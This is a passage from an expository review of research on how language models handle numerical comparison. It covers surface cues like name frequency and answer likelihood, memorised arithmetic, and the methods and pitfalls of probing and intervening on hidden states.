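*Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests with 29 models from eight families. RoBERTa-large again did well, scoring 99% on ages and 87% on objects. The best model was T5-XL, a 2.8-billion-weight model from Google that learned to fill in missing stretches of text. It scored 100% on ages and 90% on objects with no task training.

Larger T5 models did better. The two smallest were at chance on ages, and the next size up reached 94%. But size alone was not enough, because the equally large XL model from a revised version, T5 1.1, scored 49%. The two versions differ in several ways. One is that Google mixed labelled examples of question answering and other tasks into the original T5's training but left them out of version 1.1's. The original T5's 100% is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can learn from text prediction alone than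 RoBERTa's 98%.

None of the 29 models did much better than chance on three-way age comparison. T5-XL scored 34%, and the best result was 38%. Lialin and colleagues suggest that current pretraining methods cannot teach such tasks, but their evidence is too narrow to support this, since it covers a few phrasings and models with at most 2.8 billion weights. After fine-tuning, most of the models they tested got nearly every three-way question right. RoBERTa-large reached 100%, compared with 49% when Talmor and colleagues trained only the small network on top. A perfect score after fine-tuning therefore does not show that the pretrained model could do the task at all.

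GPT-2 needed a different procedure, because a next-word model cannot use the words after a gap. Lialin and colleagues put each candidate into the sentence, added up the log-probabilities of all the words and chose the more probable sentence. Apart from the smallest version, the GPT-2 models got about 80% right for people aged 10 to 20 and about 20% for people in their thirties. If these groups refer to the first person in the sentence, a model that always answered "younger" would produce much the same pattern, since most of the other people in the test are older than a teenager and younger than someone of 38. This would also explain why the medium and XL versions scored 50% and 52% overall. GPT-2 large scored 70%, so it must have done more than always answer "younger".

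Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points in 6% of model-task combinations. A full stop has no bearing on who is older, so any single score depends partly on the exact form of the prompt.

### When the ability appears during pretraining

If pretraining supplies an ability, we should be able to watch that ability appear. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a new copy of RoBERTa-base on about 205 gigabytes of text, saved it at 62 points during training and gave each saved version a range of tests, including several from oLMpics. The model learned grammar quickly. On one set of linguistic tests, 97% of the total improvement came in the first fifth of training. Facts and common sense took longer, and most of the oLMpics abilities never developed reliably.

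The model's accuracy on object comparison stayed at chance throughout pretraining. On always-never, it did best before training, when its weights were still random, and then got worse. Its accuracy on antonyms rose quickly, fell for much of the first half of training and rose again towards the end. A single test at the end of pretraining would not have shown how accuracy changed along the way.

The study by Liu and colleagues cannot show when RoBERTa-large learned to compare the sizes of objects, or what made the difference. They used RoBERTa-base because of the cost, and Talmor and colleagues had already found that it performed at chance on this task.

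Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the original eight tasks on models from 2024 to 2026, but researchers have continued to test similar ones. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) uses questions about real people and places, such as whether one person was born before another, so the model has to recall both dates. A simple linear method predicted the yes-or-no outcome from the hidden states almost perfectly for births and deaths, but less reliably for which of two places has the higher latitude. The paper's behavioural tests showed a similar pattern.

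The nearest successor to oLMpics is *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Elazar co-wrote. It covers nine comparisons, such as which of two countries has the larger area. Its main models are from the OLMo-2 family, whose training text and intermediate versions are public. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but OLMo-2's training text mentions France about three times as often. A model that chose the name it had seen more often would get this pair wrong. This strategy still works fairly well across all countries, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more.

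At each saved point in training, Chan and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the language model's choices from how often each name had occurred so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. They then removed each of these predictors in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. At first, the language models mostly chose the more frequent name. Later they favoured the name in a particular position. Their answers tracked the true values only after that, if at all.

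When comparing the areas of countries, the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights never got beyond favouring answers in a particular position. The 13-billion model's answers began to track the true areas after about a trillion tokens of text, and the 32-billion model's after about 400 billion. Comparing two countries may well be harder than comparing a pen with a house, but the 7-billion model's failure shows that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee the ability to compare sizes, even in a model about 20 times the size of RoBERTa-large.

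Each comparison came in two versions, one about the larger value and one about the smaller. After 9 billion tokens of training, name frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine about the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. At this stage the model was ignoring whether the question was about the larger or smaller value, much as RoBERTa-large ignored "born in".

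Chan and colleagues tested whether the training text causes these stages by training small models of 163 million weights on altered texts. With ordinary text alone, the models never learned to compare countries. They still failed when 0.01% of the text was sentences stating the right comparison, but at 0.1% they began to succeed after about 2,500 training steps. At 1%, they succeeded within the first 1,000 steps and skipped the stage of favouring a position. When all countries appeared about equally often in the text, the models showed almost no early preference for common names and learned the right answers faster.

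The small models could have memorised the answers instead of comparing two areas, because they had trained on the same countries in the same sentence that the test used. Memorised answers would track the true values as well as computed ones. But the experiment does show that the amount of relevant text and the frequencies of the names can determine whether a model learns the task. Chan and colleagues could not vary the large models' training text in this way, so this explanation is plausible but untested for those models.

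*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why RoBERTa-large could compare two ages but not three. The study followed nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, as they learned 91 small tasks during pretraining. Some tasks were simple, such as putting a word in capitals, and others combined simple ones, such as changing "run" to "running" and then capitalising it. The models tended to learn the tasks in a similar order, starting with copying, and usually learned a combination only after its parts. Finding the oldest of three people is also a combination, because the model has to make several comparisons and then report the person's place in the list. On this evidence, a model that can compare two ages but not pick the oldest of three is at an ordinary intermediate stage of learning, so its failure with three people is no reason to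 dismiss its success with two.

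## Surface cues that can stand in for numerical reasoning

A surface cue is a feature of the wording or of word frequencies that predicts the right answer without the computation the task should require. Much of a model's score can come from such cues, even when it compares two ages correctly. Early in training, for example, the OLMo-2 models relied on the frequency of a country's name when they compared countries.

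Two results together show that a model relies on a cue. A simple predictor given only the cue must score well, because otherwise the cue could not explain the model's success. The model's accuracy must also fall when the experimenter removes the cue or makes it point to the wrong answer. Without this drop, the predictor's score shows only that the cue is enough to do well on the test, and the model may not be using it.

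### Fame, position and association

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The questions covered ten quantities, including the heights of buildings and the atomic numbers of elements. They also asked each model for the figures themselves, and its choices often contradicted its own figures. Ranking the two items by the model's figures gave substantially more correct answers than asking the model to choose.

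Lehmann and colleagues then measured the influence of three features: how famous each name is, which name comes first, and whether a name's static word vector is closer to words like "longest" or words like "shortest". In ordinary questions these overlap. Mount Everest, for example, is famous, it is the tallest mountain, and its name often appears near the word "tallest". They therefore built a balanced set of questions in which each feature favoured the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other features and of whether the model's own figures gave the right order.

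For each feature, they divided the model's accuracy when the feature favoured the right answer by its accuracy when it favoured the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Position mattered most, with a ratio of almost 2 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. (Position is a bias rather than a cue, since the larger item is equally likely to come first or second.) The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association.

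A simple statistical model using only these three features predicted the smallest language models' choices better than the models' own figures did. For the larger models, the figures were the better predictor, though not by a wide margin.

### Common numbers

Arithmetic offers a different kind of shortcut, because a model may have memorised some of the answers. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose training text is public, so they could count how often each number occurs in it. They asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second number from 1 to 50. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over the second numbers. Their performance gap is

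Δ = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of first numbers − accuracy for the least frequent 10%.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth, so it got at most 22.4% right for the rarest. For addition, it got 88.2% right overall, and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in the training text.

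How often 24 appears in the training text does not indicate the product of 24 and 18. But if a number often appears near its multiples in that text, a model can recall a product without calculating it. When Razeghi and colleagues ranked questions by how often the first number occurs within a few words of the right answer, the multiplication gap grew to 89.9 points. We would expect this if GPT-J was recalling many of its answers.

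The gap is probably larger than the effect of frequency alone, because small and round numbers such as 2 and 10 are both common in text and easy to multiply. Numbers of similar size make a fairer comparison, and GPT-J's accuracy on multiplications of 23 and of 24 still differed by more than 20 points. Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency caused the gap, because they could not rule out other differences between common and rare numbers.

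They also found that, with eight worked examples, GPT-J converted decades to years with 99.6% accuracy and no gap, but years to months with 45.4% accuracy and a gap of 55 points. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero to the end, which works equally well for common and rare numbers. Converting years to months requires multiplying by 12, and GPT-J does not seem to have had a reliable procedure for that.

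GPT-J got 1.6% of the additions right without worked examples and 88.2% with two. Two examples can hardly have taught it to add, so they probably showed it what kind of answer to give.

### Answers that are likely as text

Next-word training teaches a model which continuations are common. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would therefore do better when the right answer is common text, even if the question has only one right answer. They tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with several tasks, including counting letters or words in lists of 1 to 100 items.

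In one example, GPT-4 correctly answered "30" when asked to count 30 letters, but gave the same answer when there were 29. "30" is much more common in text than "29". Across all list lengths, GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters had an absolute rank correlation of 0.88 with how common the right number is and 0.76 with how large it is (accuracy falls as numbers get larger). Frequency was also the better predictor for word lists and for GPT-3.5.

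Since small numbers tend to be common, McCoy and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency separately from that of size. They took numbers that are much more common than their neighbours and compared the models' accuracy on them with accuracy on the numbers one or two above and below. The average size was the same in both groups, but the models did much better on the common numbers.

A model could make these mistakes even if it had counted the list approximately. Suppose its count gives 29 a weight of 0.4 and 30 a weight of 0.3, and "30" is three times as common in text as "29". If the model multiplies each weight by how common the number is, 29 gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and 30 gets 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so it answers "30". If its count were more precise, with weights of 0.95 and 0.02, 29 would win by 0.95 to 0.06. A preference for common answers therefore causes the most errors when the count is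 uncertain. By contrast, a model that ignored the list altogether would give the same number for a list of 12 as for a list of 29.

How common a task is also affects accuracy. GPT-4 got 33% of questions right when asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. It got none right when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use. The difference remained when McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers, so how common the answers were can't explain it.

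GPT-4's accuracy at sorting lists varied with how common the requested order is in web text. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse. Ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, some of the tests previously given to GPT-4. Its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely ones, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4. The new model was much better, but the likelihood of the answer still made a large difference.

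The effect of task rarity shrank more. o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, including the two formulas. A gap reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that start with "i". The follow-up did not include counting, so it does not show whether o1-preview still favoured round numbers on that task.

### Facts that text seldom states

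A model may also give a common number because its training text rarely states the correct one. People seldom write that a bird has two legs because it is obvious. A model that had only learned that "four" often comes before "legs" would output "four" for birds as well.

In *Birds have four legs?!*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) built a test called NumerSense from 13,600 sentences, each with a number word missing. BERT and RoBERTa did poorly without further training. After fine-tuning, the best model reached 54%, compared with 96% for people.

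NumerSense mainly tests knowledge, because filling in the blank requires recalling a fact, with little or no calculation. A model that gets the number of legs on a bird wrong may still be able to count legs in a description or compare two with four. The scores are also six years old and come from models far smaller than today's.

Current models still recall facts better when more has been written about the subject. In 2023, GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures in McCoy and colleagues' test and for 23% of the least mentioned. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured factual recall in GPT-5.4 for three groups of subjects, using the number of entries about each subject in the Wikidata database as a measure of popularity. Recall, the share of the reference facts that the model produced, rose from 24% for the least popular group to 39% for the most popular.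 Precision, the share of its statements that were correct, rose only from 76% to 79%. With less popular subjects, GPT-5.4 mostly left out more facts rather than getting a larger share of its statements wrong. A model that can't recall the lengths of two rivers has to guess which is longer or fall back on a cue.

### Memorised problem templates

A model can memorise the whole solution to a word problem. GSM8K is a widely used collection of school mathematics problems, and Ni reports that leading models get more than 95% of them right. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether such scores depend on the particular problems by turning GSM8K problems into templates and filling them with new numbers. A companion test, GSM-NoOp, adds numbers that don't affect the answer.

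Changing the numbers in a problem and adding an irrelevant detail detect different kinds of memorisation. Suppose a problem says that a baker makes 12 loaves and sells 5, and asks how many are left. A model that has memorised the answer 7 will fail if the baker makes 31 loaves and sells 14. A model that has memorised a template, in which "makes", "sells" and "left" mean subtract, will get this right, and it will have actually subtracted 14 from 31. But it may go wrong if the problem adds that 3 of the loaves are slightly smaller than the others, because the template has no rule for the 3.

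A model can score lower on the new versions by chance, even if it had not memorised the old ones. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.2 points, so a gap of 8 points could arise by chance. Before drawing conclusions from a drop of this size, an experimenter should test many versions of each problem and compare the model's answers problem by problem.

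If the new numbers are harder than the old ones, even a model that truly calculates might make more mistakes on the new version, and adding more questions will not fix this. Subtracting 14 from 31, for example, involves borrowing, while subtracting 5 from 12 hardly does. Every model tested could then show the same drop, which would look like widespread memorisation. Matching the old and new numbers for difficulty avoids this problem. GSM-Ranges, another variant that Ni describes, deliberately varies how large the numbers are so that researchers can measure the effect of size.

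### One size score per word

A program could answer "Is a nail larger than a house?" from the word "nail" alone, without comparing the two objects. Suppose it gives every object a fixed size score and answers "smaller" if the first object's score is in the bottom half, and "larger" otherwise. It is always right when the two objects come from opposite halves and right about half the time when they come from the same half, so it would score about 75% over all pairs.

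Static word vectors can supply such scores. Grand, Blank and colleagues (*Semantic projection*, 2018) subtracted the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from those for "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the results to get a direction in the vector space that runs from small to large. An object's score is the dot product of its vector with this direction.

As a toy example, suppose two numbers represent each word, with "large" at (2, 5) and "small" at (2, 1). Subtracting "small" from "large" gives (0, 4), and a word's score is its dot product with this difference. If "nail" is (6, 1), its score is 0 × 6 + 4 × 1 = 4. If "house" is (3, 4), its score is 16, so the program correctly ranks a house as larger than a nail. If "sun" is (1, 3), its score is 12, so the program wrongly ranks the sun as smaller than a house.

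Grand and colleagues compared real scores of this kind with people's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as the size of animals or the danger of sports. In the median case, the scores put 65% of pairs in the same order as the average rating, where chance is 50%. People agreed with one another on about 73%. Results varied greatly, from a correlation with people's ratings of 0.94 for the gender of first names to a slightly negative one for how expensive cities are. The method worked fairly well for the size of animals, so word associations can provide a rough size score, but a program that relied on them would make many mistakes.

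The pattern of those mistakes can show how a model answers. The table compares the program that uses only the first object with one that subtracts the two fixed scores and one that compares the sizes described in the prompt.

| Change to the question | First object's score only | Difference of two fixed scores | Sizes described in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two objects | Often gives the same answer | Reverses its answer | Reverses its answer |
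| Include one object with a badly wrong score | Errors when that object comes first | Errors against every object between its true and assigned places | No errors if the prompt states the sizes |
| Ask about a ten-metre nail and a doll's house | Still "smaller" | Still "smaller" | "Larger" |

For some pairs, RoBERTa-large answered "larger" whichever object came first. This would happen if the model relied mainly on the first object, or if it subtracted one object's score from the other's but was biased towards "larger" when the scores were close.

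The doll's house is the most informative case. A model that stores accurate typical sizes and subtracts them is comparing quantities, and it will pass the other two tests. But it can compare only objects of typical size, and its answers don't change when the prompt describes an unusual one. Word association had only a small effect in Lehmann and colleagues' balanced test, which suggests that scores from static vectors explain few of the choices newer models make. A language model could still be using more accurate fixed scores that it learned itself.

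### Uneven learning or no ability

A natural reply to these findings is that people are also better with familiar numbers. Someone who knows 12 × 12 by heart may need a pencil for 13 × 17, but we would still say they can multiply. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which bilingual people did better on mathematical problems in the language they had practised in. On this view, frequency effects show that a model has learned some cases better than others, not that it lacks the ability.

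Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the absence of a performance gap between common and rare numbers may be a necessary condition for reasoning, but many people would fail to meet it. The size of the gap and the performance on rare numbers still matter. GPT-J added fairly well overall and did somewhat worse with rarer numbers, which looks like an uneven ability. Its multiplication was mostly wrong outside the common cases, which looks much more like memorised answers with little procedure behind them.

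People can often make up for unfamiliar numbers by working more slowly. McCoy and colleagues expect people to show smaller frequency effects than GPT-4 on tasks like theirs, because people are better at applying one procedure to every case, but they did not test this. The results for o1-preview suggest that writing out intermediate steps helps models in a similar way. The model nearly closed the performance gap between common and rare tasks, but not the gap between likely and unlikely answers.

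Some arithmetic errors may come from imprecise information about particular numbers. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found that the precision of the vectors for number tokens explained a large part of models' errors in elementary arithmetic. Adjusting the vectors to fit a regular pattern reduced the errors, which should not have helped much if the models had no procedure for arithmetic. These results support the idea that models learn numbers unevenly, but they do not show that the less precise vectors belong to rarer numbers.

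Lehmann and colleagues' comparisons give the reply its best support, but only for larger models. The 32-billion-weight models tended to follow their own figures when the two were far apart, and cues such as fame when the figures were close or unreliable, which is a sensible way to guess. The smallest models hardly made this distinction. Some models with 7 or 8 billion weights gave more accurate figures than much larger ones but made worse choices, so their mistakes did not come from a lack of knowledge.

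Asking the Qwen3 models to reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Their choices also agreed with their figures more often, though not always. When Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the written reasoning, they found that a model often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce figures to justify it. Better scores from reasoning models therefore do not alone show that the models reached their answers by comparing figures.

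## What reading information out of a model can show

A model's answers, and even its written reasoning, often don't show whether the model compared any quantities, so researchers also train probes on its hidden states. These probes often score well, but researchers need further tests to find out what a good score means.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed Meta's Llama-2 models for the years in which historical figures died. They ran 37,539 names, such as "Cleopatra" and "Carl Sagan", through each model and saved the hidden state of each name's last token at every layer. For each layer, they fitted a linear probe to most of the names and tested it on the rest.

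In the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion weights, each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,096 weights of its own. That is enough to fit accidental patterns in the training names. Ridge regression limits this by penalising large weights. If the rows of the matrix **A** are the hidden states and the vector **y** holds the years, ridge regression finds the weights **w** that minimise

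‖**y** − **Aw**‖² + λ‖**w**‖².

The first term is the sum of the squared errors, and the second is λ times the sum of the squared weights. The solution is **w** = (**A**ᵀ**A** + λ**I**)⁻¹**A**ᵀ**y**, where **I** is the identity matrix. With λ at zero, the probe fits the training names as closely as it can, and a larger λ makes it rely less on patterns that only a few names support. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out one training name at a time and predicting its year from the others. The test names must not be used to choose λ or the layer to report, because that would inflate the score.

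The usual score is R², which compares the probe with a program that guesses the average every time:

R² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) / (the total squared error from guessing the average).

Suppose three people died in 1700, 1800 and 1900, and the probe predicts 1720, 1800 and 1880. Its squared errors add up to 800, while guessing the average, 1800, for everyone gives 20,000, so R² is 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. R² also depends on how spread out the true values are. If the three people had died in 1790, 1800 and 1810, the same errors of 20 years would give an R² of −3.

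For the 7-billion-weight model, Gurnee and Tegmark report an R² of 0.79. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiment and got 0.78, with half the predictions off by more than 95 years.

### Four claims that one score may seem to support

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The name carries information about when the person died | None from inside the model |
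| The model makes this information easy to read | A simple probe does well on new names, and better than it does on an untrained network |
| The model has computed something beyond the name's simple features | The probe beats the best prediction from those features alone |
| The model uses the information to answer | Changing the information inside the model changes the answer to match |

A model computes its hidden states from the input, so they cannot contain more information than the input does. In this statistical sense, a name that identifies a person contains that person's year of death, even though nobody could work out the year without knowing some history. The digits of a number likewise fully determine its size, so it is unsurprising that some probe can recover the size from the hidden states.

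### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can score well by learning the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word a random category and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

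selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising random labels, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo.

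*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they make pure memorisation the best strategy, unlike in the real task. A control task always gives "love" the same label, although in real text it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. This probe got 74% of the control task's random labels right, so its selectivity was low, but other tests suggested that it learned less by itself than the alternatives did.

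Researchers still use selectivity, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for R² as well as for accuracy. But selectivity adds little when every test item is new, as in the test of death years. Memorising random labels does not help a probe with names outside its training set, so any probe will fail the control task.

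An untrained network is a more useful control in that case. Its random weights still turn different tokens into different hidden states, so a probe can read some features of the text from them. If the trained model scores higher, the difference comes from training. This control can change a study's conclusion. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) used the hidden states of Pythia models to predict people's reading times and brain activity. After subtracting the scores of untrained copies, the study found that the gain from training was mostly smaller in larger models. Larger models have longer hidden states, which help a linear fit even before training.

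### What simple features already predict

Static word vectors can show how much of a probe's score comes from word associations, which untrained networks cannot show because they have learned none. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and got an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for the year of death, well below Llama-2's 0.78. Much of the difference came from identifying the person. With a static vector for each person's Wikipedia article, R² rose to 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same people. A probe can evidently reach 0.80 without contextual processing once it is clear who the name refers to. Llama-2 and the static vectors may both still have something like a timeline.

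Group membership can also inflate a probe's score. Suppose a model's hidden states contained a separate marker for each century but no information about their order. A probe could give each marker a weight equal to the middle year of its century. Barenholtz found that a person's century alone gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, so this probe would score almost perfectly. But the order of the centuries would have come from the probe's training labels, not from the model. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the same worry about countries and latitude.

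To test for this, researchers leave a whole group out of the probe's training. Gurnee and Tegmark measured how often the probe placed other people closer to someone's true year of death than it placed that person. Random predictions would give 50%. For the 7-billion-weight model, the figure was 12.9% with every century in training and 13.3% when they left out the person's century. Barenholtz held out larger blocks, each with a fifth of the people, and Llama-2's R² fell to 0.19. The earliest and latest blocks require the probe to extrapolate, which is harder than filling a gap between known centuries. Together, these results suggest that Llama-2 represents some of the order of the centuries, but that much of the match to actual dates comes from the probe's training. For numbers, researchers could similarly train a probe on values up to 500 and test it on values from 501 to 1,000.

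A simple feature sometimes accounts for nearly all the variation in the quantity a probe is trained to predict. Suppose a probe predicts the base-10 logarithm of numbers between 1 and a million, chosen evenly on a logarithmic scale. The logarithms range from 0 to 6, and the number of digits determines each one to within one unit. A program that used only the number of digits would therefore get an R² of about 1 − 1/36, or 0.97. If all the numbers had three digits, the same program would score 0, so a probe that scored 0.97 would be using much more information than the number of digits.

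Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a measure. The floor is the R² reachable from a chosen set of simple features, and the ceiling is the R² reachable from the entire input. The measure is the share of the gap between them that the probe covers:

U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In the example with numbers up to a million, the ceiling is 1 because the digits determine the number. A probe with an R² of 0.99 has a U of about 0.64.

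Garg tested the measure on small transformers trained to combine simulated studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance, which is higher for noisier estimates. The true effect also varies from study to study, by an amount not given in the input. The best weight for a study is 1 / (sampling variance + variance between studies), so the network has to infer the hidden variance from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe predicted the logarithm of the sum of these weights. Garg calculated the floor from the sampling variances alone.

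On data like those in training, the probe's R² was 0.64, which gives

U = (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise caused most of the scatter. R² fell to 0.40, but U did not fall:

U = (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82.

The noisier estimates contained much less information about the hidden variance, which lowered the probe's ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still recovered about the same share of the information available. The network's squared prediction error also rose at least twelvefold, which could easily have been mistaken for a breakdown in its representation.

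U is only as reliable as its floor and ceiling. If the chosen features leave out an easy cue, the floor is too low and the model gets credit for the cue. For published probes of language models, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1. Some of the published claims held up, including one about places on a world map, but others did not.

A small GPT was trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, less than the 80% that a program would score if it knew who had placed each disc but ignored all the flips. Later researchers probed for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" instead and reached 99%, where ignoring the flips would score 81%. The network had computed the effect of the flips, but it represented each disc as belonging to the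 player whose turn it was or to the opponent, so the original linear probe could not detect it.

Another approach is to compare the real target with an invented one. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave the robot's first and last positions but none in between. A probe for the positions in between might compute them itself from the commands stored in the hidden states. To check for this, Jin and Rinard trained another probe on the positions the robot would have reached if the commands had meant something else. If the probes were computing the positions themselves, the real and invented positions should be about equally easy to read, provided the invented rules are no more complicated. The real positions were easier to read, so the model had computed something about them.

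### Whether the model uses the information

A network can represent information that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still distinguished past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Much of this information seems to have come from the static word vectors the networks started with, since probes scored only 60% to 63% on networks that started with random vectors.

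To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher has to change the hidden state and check how the model's answers change. In the toy model from the introduction to probes, the hidden state for "10" was (0.2, 1.1), and the probe used only the first entry. Erasing the decoded direction sets that entry to 0, giving (0, 1.1). Changing the state to (0.4, 1.1) instead makes the probe return 20. If the model uses this direction, erasing it should make its answers less accurate, and changing the entry to 0.4 should make it answer as if the prompt had said 20.

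In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. To erase a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with new probes until none beat guessing the most common label. Probes could tell where phrases began 85% of the time, yet erasing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Erasing part-of-speech information lowered it from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy.

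Erasure can remove too much. For one grammatical property, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran three of the experiments. In two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the original method could not show that BERT used it. Two newer methods needed to remove at most 45 directions. With these, erasing the property always did more damage than random removal, which barely affected BERT. The results from the newer methods therefore support the claim that BERT uses these properties.

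Altering a direction can give stronger evidence than erasing it, because it lets researchers predict a particular new answer instead of just more mistakes. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), moving the model's hidden state for a person along a "birth year" direction made the model give an earlier or later year, depending on which way and how far the state was moved. The effect can be uneven. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) altered the decoded positions of objects in a scene, and the model's answer changed to match in all 100 cases for "left" but in only 5 of 100 for "behind".

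Activation patching can show, without a probe, that a model uses a piece of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving some of its internal values, and inserting them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", those values carry information about the landmark, and the model uses that information to answer. For numbers, the choice of what to swap matters. Replacing the whole hidden state of "21" with that of "41" at an early layer is almost the same as typing a different number, so it does not show whether the model used the number's magnitude or recognised its digits.

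A patch can have no effect even when the model uses the information. Some models have backup attention heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and in one study they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If a model needs two components together, restoring only one of them after disrupting both will also change nothing. Positive results also need careful interpretation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions can depend on how researchers disrupt the prompt and measure the effect. Some disruptions seem to push a model into states that do not occur in normal use.

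An intervention may also change something other than the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped hidden states while a model was writing out its reasoning. This often changed which possible answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper reports this result as exploratory because no threshold for a negligible effect was set in advance. Still, a probe that seems to detect a model's decision may be detecting only the next few words the model will write.

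### Crediting a model with too much or too little

Researchers who don't check how well the input alone predicts the answer can credit a model with information that is plain from the text. One well-known set of probes predicts whether statements are true, including statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. Garg found that short runs of letters and words were enough to classify 97% to 99% of these number statements correctly. For example, a statement that starts with a large number and continues "is larger than" is usually true. A high probe score on these statements alone therefore doesn't show that the model compared the numbers. But probes trained on the number statements also reached 97% on statements about Spanish translations, where the same surface features did no better than chance. The models did represent something like truth, and this transfer is much better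 evidence of it than the score on number statements.

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the information needed to answer it correctly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered 50% to 70% correctly, and two of them almost always chose the second number. Yet linear probes on the same models' hidden states picked the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap for questions about which of two things causes the other.

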